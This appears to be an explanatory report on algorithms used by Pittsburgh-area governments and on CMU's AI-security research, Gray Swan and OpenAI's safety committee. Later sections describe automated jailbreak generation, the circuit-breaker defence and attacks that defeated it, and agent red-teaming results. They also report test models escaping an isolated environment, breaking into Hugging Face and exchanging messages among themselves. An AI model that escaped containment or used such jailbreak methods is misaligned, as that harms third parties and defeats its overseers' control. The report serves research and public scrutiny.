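*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020), a study by CMU researchers, examined how screeners used the AFST's scores. A technical fault had caused the tool to show some wrong scores, so the researchers could compare how screeners responded to correct and incorrect ones. Screeners' decisions generally moved closer to the scores once they had the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They seem to have noticed when a score did not fit what else they knew.

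Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared screeners' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children, while screeners using it produced a 9-point gap. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and corrected for factors the tool could not take into account, such as the details of the allegation.

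The county correctly called the comparison hypothetical, because it never let the tool decide alone. That matters for judging the county's practice, but the comparison also shows what could go wrong if a busy agency started treating the score as the decision.

The AFST can have reduced racial disparities even if, as the other study found, people reduced the disparities in the AFST, because the two studies made different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners before and after they got the tool, while Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with the tool by itself. The gap was roughly 20 points for the algorithm alone, 11 for screeners alone, and 8 or 9 for screeners with the algorithm. The studies used different samples and years, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the gap was smaller when screeners used the algorithm than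 with either alone.

Other disagreements come from the choice of outcome. A gap may narrow for one outcome, such as investigations, but not for another, such as opened cases or removals. The model also changed several times, so a fault in the 2016 version may not exist in a later one.

A narrower gap also does not mean that fewer Black families are investigated. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool led to investigations of more high-risk white families whom screeners would previously have missed. That is an improvement if investigations mostly protect children, but if they mostly harm families, the county has spread the harm more evenly between Black and white families.

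### Objections to the design

Critics have also objected to the data. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group critical of how readily agencies take children from their parents, adopted the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's phrase "poverty profiling". A family that relies on public services leaves records in the county's database, while a wealthier family can pay for private treatment and leave none. The county recognised this problem and sought data from private insurers to make its records more representative. It reportedly reached an agreement with UPMC, the region's largest health system.

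In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that does statistical work on rights abuses, argued that the model's developers had made policy decisions through technical choices. Using the highest score in a household, for example, gives a large family more chances to reach the threshold. Ranking families from 1 to 20 makes some of them "high risk" by comparison with others, whatever their actual chance of having a child removed. Old records of juvenile probation or mental health treatment can also count against parents, who cannot erase them.

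The county generally says that the AFST summarises information screeners could already see, and that people make the decisions. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a machine is taking children away. It is a weaker answer to concerns about the thresholds, because the default at 18 clearly changes what people decide, since the county would otherwise have little reason to keep it.

The Associated Press reported in January 2023 that lawyers in the US Justice Department's civil rights division were looking into complaints that the AFST could discriminate against parents with disabilities, whom federal law protects. The county replied that such parents may need additional support and services. They may, but the county's immediate use of the AFST is to decide whether to investigate them. No finding by the department appears to have become public.

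Oregon stopped using a child welfare algorithm, and California abandoned plans for one, partly because of concerns about race. Allegheny County kept the AFST. In September 2026 its website still described the tool as in use and said the county had advised other jurisdictions on similar ones.

### The task force and its seven recommendations

The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms began work in 2020 and reported in 2022. Its 21 members included computer scientists, lawyers, social work researchers, a paediatrician who studies child abuse, and leaders of local charities. Two local foundations paid for the work. A separate panel of seven city and county officials advised the members but did not sign the report. Neither the city nor the county had to follow the task force's advice.

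The task force defined a public algorithmic system as any system, software or process that uses computation to aid or replace government decisions affecting people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. The definition is deliberately broad, covering both the AFST and the software that times traffic lights.

The task force recommended more scrutiny for systems that could do more harm, so that small projects would not face excessive paperwork. It borrowed a framework from Gretchen Greene, an AI governance researcher, in which a system's risk depends on how serious the worst outcome would be, whether people can opt out, and how easily they can challenge a result. By these standards, a phone app that detects potholes is low risk, while systems used in child protection and criminal sentencing are high risk.

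The task force's main positive example was the county's handling of the AFST, which contrasted with the police's secretive hot spot program. The county had invited competing proposals, held six meetings (three of them open to the community), commissioned an ethical review and published outside evaluations.

The task force did not audit the AFST or any other system. It wanted rules that would work for many agencies, so it studied how they chose and introduced their tools. That was a sensible way to write general recommendations, but being open about a tool does not show that it is accurate or fair. The task force also attributed several favourable conclusions about the AFST to the Stanford evaluation when it had taken them from the county's summary. The task force did not mention that the gain in accuracy had faded faster for Black children.

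The task force also had connections to the tool, which it disclosed in its report. One member, CMU statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, had worked with the tool's developers, and another had helped the county choose those developers. The director of the county's human services department sat on the advisory panel.

Residents had a lower opinion of the AFST than the task force did. At the task force's public sessions, people asked the county to explain what problem the AFST solved and to show that the tool's data were accurate. Many wanted algorithms that would direct help to families instead of singling them out for enforcement. Because of the pandemic, only two sessions took place in person, with 47 people in total.

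### What residents knew

*The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke, Farzan and colleagues, 2023) reports responses from 1,566 residents in April and May 2021. Only 8 per cent said they knew of any algorithm that the city or county used to help make decisions. Another 25 per cent were unsure.

The 8 per cent figure probably understates what people knew, because many evidently knew of a system without thinking of it as an algorithm. When the survey listed eight local systems, only 34 per cent said they had heard of none. Half had heard of the smart traffic lights, and 29 per cent had heard of the predictive policing tool.

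Of respondents, 73 per cent worried about transparency and 65 per cent about a lack of public involvement. Like the task force, they distinguished between uses, with 71 per cent approving of algorithms in transport but only 37 per cent in social services or criminal justice. Non-white respondents were two to three times as likely as white respondents to strongly oppose their use.

The researchers emailed 7,982 people on a University of Pittsburgh registry of research volunteers, and about a fifth completed the survey. Registry members without email addresses, who were more often older, Black or less educated, were not invited. The researchers weighted the answers to match the county's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and income. But people who volunteer for research may know more about algorithms, or worry about them more, than their neighbours do, and weighting cannot correct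 for that.

### What the governments did with the advice

Neither the city nor the county appears to have adopted the seven recommendations as a set, though the county was already following some of the recommended practices.

| Recommendation | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Involve the public, with more effort for riskier systems | County did this for the AFST before the report; no general rule known |
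| Tell the public about planned systems and later changes | No general rule known |
| Get outside reviews of riskier systems | County published a second Stanford evaluation of the AFST |
| Check planned purchases for algorithms | No known change to purchasing rules |
| List systems on a public website | No known city or county registry |
| Avoid facial recognition | City's 2020 limits still leave police access to the state's system |
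| Evaluate the recommendations after a year | No known evaluation |

The registry would have been the easiest recommendation to check and probably among the cheapest to carry out. Some task force members were already building a prototype website in 2022. The county posts extensive documents about the AFST, but a registry would help the many residents who do not know the tool exists and so would not look for those documents.

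The check on purchases was meant to catch predictive features, which vendors often include in software that an agency is buying for another reason. City contracts go to council only after a department has picked a vendor, so the task force wanted staff to do the check before then.

When ChatGPT became popular in 2023, city employees started using it without waiting for permission. The city wrote standards for generative AI, which produces text or images on request. They mainly restricted risky uses, such as entering residents' private data into commercial tools. Rich Lord, PublicSource's managing editor, wrote that the city released the policy after PublicSource published a story about local governments' approach to AI. The county blocked generative AI on its computers while a working group drafted rules, PublicSource reported.

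The city updated its policy in 2025. It recommended Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which keeps what employees enter within the city's own Microsoft system, and told employees when to disclose that they had used AI. By mid-2026, the city had not published the new version. A spokeswoman said the city had focused on familiarising its staff with the guidelines, according to Public Source.

The task force's definition would cover only some uses of a chatbot. An employee who asks Copilot to summarise an application for housing aid might be making a decision about someone's rights, but one who gets help wording a newsletter is not. Because the policy is unpublished, residents cannot tell whether the city treats these uses differently. In 2026, Beth Schwanke, who served on the task force and directs the University of Pittsburgh institute that hosted it, was still calling for a single public AI policy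 for the whole city.

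## Carnegie Mellon's AI safety research, Gray Swan and the OpenAI board

A group of researchers at Carnegie Mellon studies adversarial robustness, which means how well a model keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. The errors at issue in the disputes over the hot spot program and the AFST, by contrast, were unintended. Two of the researchers, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Kolter also chairs the board committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

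### A guarantee for image classifiers

An image classifier is a model that sorts pictures into classes, such as breeds of dog. In 2013 researchers reported that changes too small for a person to see could make a classifier give the wrong answer. Others proposed defences, but stronger attacks defeated most of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter sought a defence that came with a proof in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

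Randomized smoothing starts with any ordinary classifier. Given a picture, a program makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so it tends to drown the change out. Other researchers had already proposed the technique, but they had proved weaker guarantees than it deserved. Cohen and his co-authors found the exact one:

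R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- R is the guaranteed radius. To measure an attack, square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. If the result is less than R, the attack cannot change the majority answer.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, or roughly how strong it is.
- pA is the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and pB is the probability that it gives the runner-up.
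- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 99 per cent of the curve lies below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

If σ is 0.5 and the classifier answers "beagle" on 99 per cent of noisy copies and "basset hound" on the other 1 per cent, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 1 could change one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by about 3 per cent each.

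Nobody knows how the classifier behaves around the altered picture, so the proof uses the worst classifier that would still label 99 per cent of noisy copies of the original "beagle". That classifier divides all possible pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the picture a distance of 1, it still labels about 63 per cent of noisy copies of the altered picture "beagle", so "beagle" wins. That share falls to 50 per cent only at a distance of 1.16. The proof assumes nothing else about the classifier, so it works for a neural network of any size.

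The protection reduces accuracy, because noisy pictures are harder to classify. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes, a smoothed classifier with σ at 0.25 was right on about 67 per cent of test pictures, and provably right on 49 per cent against every attack within a radius of 0.5. With σ at 1, it was right on only 44 per cent, and provably right within a radius of 3 on 12 per cent. These figures are modest, but smoothing was the only defence with a proof that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet pictures. A program has to estimate pA and pB by sampling, so there is a small chance that a given guarantee is wrong.

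Such guarantees are hard to extend to language models. They cover small changes to a list of numbers, but a prompt is made of words, and swapping a single word can reverse its meaning. Someone attacking a chatbot also has no reason to keep the changes small, since the prompt doesn't have to resemble an original.

Voting is also awkward with a chatbot, because it can word the same answer in countless ways, whereas a classifier picks from a fixed list. Researchers can vote on something simpler instead, such as whether each answer is a refusal, but they then have to run a large model many times for every question. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) gave this extra computation as a drawback of SmoothLLM, a defence of this type.

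### Circuit breakers

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Andy Zou, a CMU doctoral student, reported with Kolter, Fredrikson and others in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that a program could generate jailbreaks, some of which worked on several companies' chatbots.

Developers usually respond to jailbreaks by training the model to refuse more requests. But the model can usually still write the harmful answer if someone gets past the refusal. Zou and colleagues tried to remove that ability with what they called circuit breakers.

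As a language model writes, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The researchers reasoned that a harmful answer should produce similar representations whichever jailbreak led to it. They therefore targeted the representations rather than the prompts, retraining the model so that its representations change when it starts to write something harmful.

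The researchers kept an unchanged copy of the model for comparison and gave both copies the same texts. On harmful answers, the training penalised the new model if its representations pointed in the same direction as the original's, with the penalty falling to zero once the two were at right angles. On ordinary conversations and proper refusals, it penalised any difference from the original, to keep the model useful. The first penalty dominated early in training, and the two had equal weight by the end. When the finished model begins a harmful answer, its representations diverge from the original's and it produces nonsense or stops.

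The researchers tested two small open models with nine kinds of attack and with no attack. On average, Llama 3 complied with 38.1 per cent of harmful requests without circuit breakers and 3.8 per cent with them. Mistral's rate fell from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent. A version of Mistral trained against one specific attack complied 31.7 per cent of the time. That training also lowered Mistral's score on a conversation test by about a fifth, while circuit breakers lowered it by about 1 per cent.

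The share of real users' conversations that Llama wrongly refused, which those scores do not capture, rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent in a sample. That may be acceptable, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have avoided "sacrificing utility".

The paper acknowledged other limits. The researchers concentrated on single exchanges rather than long conversations, and the protection was strongest against harms that resembled the training examples. The method also does not protect image classifiers, because a wrong label is not harmful in itself.

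An outside researcher found a more serious weakness within weeks. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, modified one of the attacks Zou and colleagues had used and succeeded every time. The attack needs direct access to the model's internal numbers, which a chatbot's users do not have, and Schwinn accepted that the finding might not apply to ordinary misuse. But Zou and colleagues had included such attacks to represent the worst case, and Schwinn's result was much worse than what they had measured. In October 2025 a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested a dozen published defences, including circuit breakers, with attacks adapted to each. Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

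Circuit breakers seem to make common jailbreaks harder, but it is still unclear what a determined attacker could do. Randomized smoothing can rule out a whole class of attacks, but only those that make small changes to the input. Nobody has yet combined the two advantages in a large language model.

In 2025 Kolter, Zou and other CMU researchers tried to make a model safer while it first learns from text, instead of waiting to teach the finished model what to refuse. They filtered out some harmful web pages and rewrote others to explain the danger. In tests on a small model, the success rate of attacks fell from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. The result is encouraging, but companies would have to train their models from scratch to use the method.

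### Gray Swan

Kolter, Fredrikson and Zou founded Gray Swan to sell this kind of expertise, and Fredrikson is its chief executive. The company did part of the work on the circuit breaker paper and was developing the paper's best-performing model, Cygnet, as a product. This is one reason Schwinn's independent test was valuable.

Gray Swan's funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), describes the company's three main products. Cygnal watches a customer's AI system and blocks behaviour that breaks the customer's rules. Shade automatically attacks a system to find weaknesses before release. Arena runs public red-teaming contests, in which people compete, with the developers' permission, to make models fail. More than 15,000 people have taken part in Arena, and Gray Swan trains Cygnal and Shade on records of over a million of their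 attacks.

In spring 2025, Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute in which people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing private data. Agents are models that can take actions such as sending emails or making payments. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded. That is only about 3 per cent, but an attacker can keep trying, and for most of the forbidden behaviours nearly every agent broke the rules within 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. Because the contestants were skilled and trying to make the agents fail, the results do not show how often agents fail for ordinary users.

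On 28 May 2026 Gray Swan announced that it had raised $40 million from investors led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. It had more than 20 customers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 11 recent system cards (developers' published reports on a new model's abilities and risks) cited its tests. In August the company moved to a larger office in Bakery Square, a Pittsburgh technology district, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *News Archives 2026* (2026).

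Through Gray Swan, CMU's research reaches products that millions of people use. A developer can find and fix a weakness before release, but the developer decides what to test and whether to delay the release. Gray Swan has no power to insist on either, while the committee that Kolter chairs at OpenAI does have that power.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced on 8 August that Kolter had joined its board and would serve on its Safety and Security Committee. At the time, the committee made recommendations, and its members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In September, OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it the authority to delay releases. Altman was no longer a member. Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, listed the four members as Kolter (who became chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

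The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised to raise money more easily. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the committee under the nonprofit and names Kolter as its chair. The chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board but can attend its meetings and see its safety information. In decisions on safety and security, the for-profit's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' interests.

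The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model stays within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This matters because the thresholds cover only the dangers OpenAI anticipated. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making any significant change to the committee's authority.

In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most*, Kolter told O'Brien (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He declined to say whether it had ever used them, because its proceedings were confidential.

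In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said that OpenAI had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the reorganisation, called this encouraging but noted that the public did not know when or why the committee had acted. It is hard to tell whether the committee intervened seriously or only asked for a few more days without knowing which models it delayed or what OpenAI changed as a result.

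In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

The committee's power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack, which happened during testing. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so testing practices were within its remit. OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

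The report also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, while OpenAI makes safety decisions every day. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire people. He was one of the critics who signed the 2026 report.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, becoming its fifth member if nobody had left. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems follow human intentions, and later advised the US government on testing AI. The OpenAI Foundation said he would observe the for-profit's board meetings without a vote. This appears to satisfy a condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that at least two nonprofit directors, including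 Kolter, be off the for-profit board within a year.

Christiano (2026) explained his decision to join in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He thought that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, but that OpenAI could reduce it considerably. He asked outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results that they could verify. The committee publishes so little that it is difficult to judge in this way.

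Later that month OpenAI scrapped the release of a new version of its Astra model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). It is unclear whether the committee asked for this or OpenAI's managers decided by themselves.

### Overseeing a customer

Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which has OpenAI as a customer, and he leads the committee that decides whether OpenAI's models are safe enough to release. If a decision angered OpenAI's managers, they could stop buying from Gray Swan. Gray Swan has not published how much OpenAI pays it, but a company with 20-odd customers would surely notice the loss of such a prominent one. The committee may also have to weigh test results that Gray Swan produced.

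Some of the incentives favour strictness. A committee that demands more testing creates work for companies that sell tests, and a delay at OpenAI could help Anthropic and Meta, which also buy from Gray Swan. These incentives might partly offset those favouring leniency, but outsiders cannot check.

There is a reasonable case for accepting some conflict of interest. Few people understand attacks on language models as well as Kolter does, and most of those who do have worked for AI companies or sold to them. A committee with no ties to the industry might struggle to tell when OpenAI's evidence was weak. Calvin has criticized OpenAI but thought Kolter was a good choice.

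Kolter's connection with Gray Swan is public. When OpenAI appointed him to its board, its announcement and Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* both called him Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. Neither mentioned any business between Gray Swan and OpenAI, though there may not have been any yet. On his website, Kolter now also calls himself a co-founder of Gray Swan, and he lists his roles at both companies in the same sentence.

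There is no public account of how OpenAI handles the conflict. The California agreement requires conflict of interest policies, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not disclosed their details. The agreement's test for independent directors does not apply to Kolter, because it covers only the for-profit's board and he does not sit on it. The critics also seem to have overlooked the issue. In their report, they counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, but did not include Kolter.

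Kolter does not appear to have announced that he would step aside from any decision, whereas Christiano promised to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job. Kolter also does not seem to have replied publicly to questions about Gray Swan. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) that he had not commented on that summer's security incidents either.

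OpenAI has been more open about outside assessors' conflicts of interest. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes the arrangements for four organisations that examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, including rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods. OpenAI could be similarly open about its own committee by publishing what it pays Gray Swan and saying whether Kolter withdraws when the committee considers Gray Swan's results.
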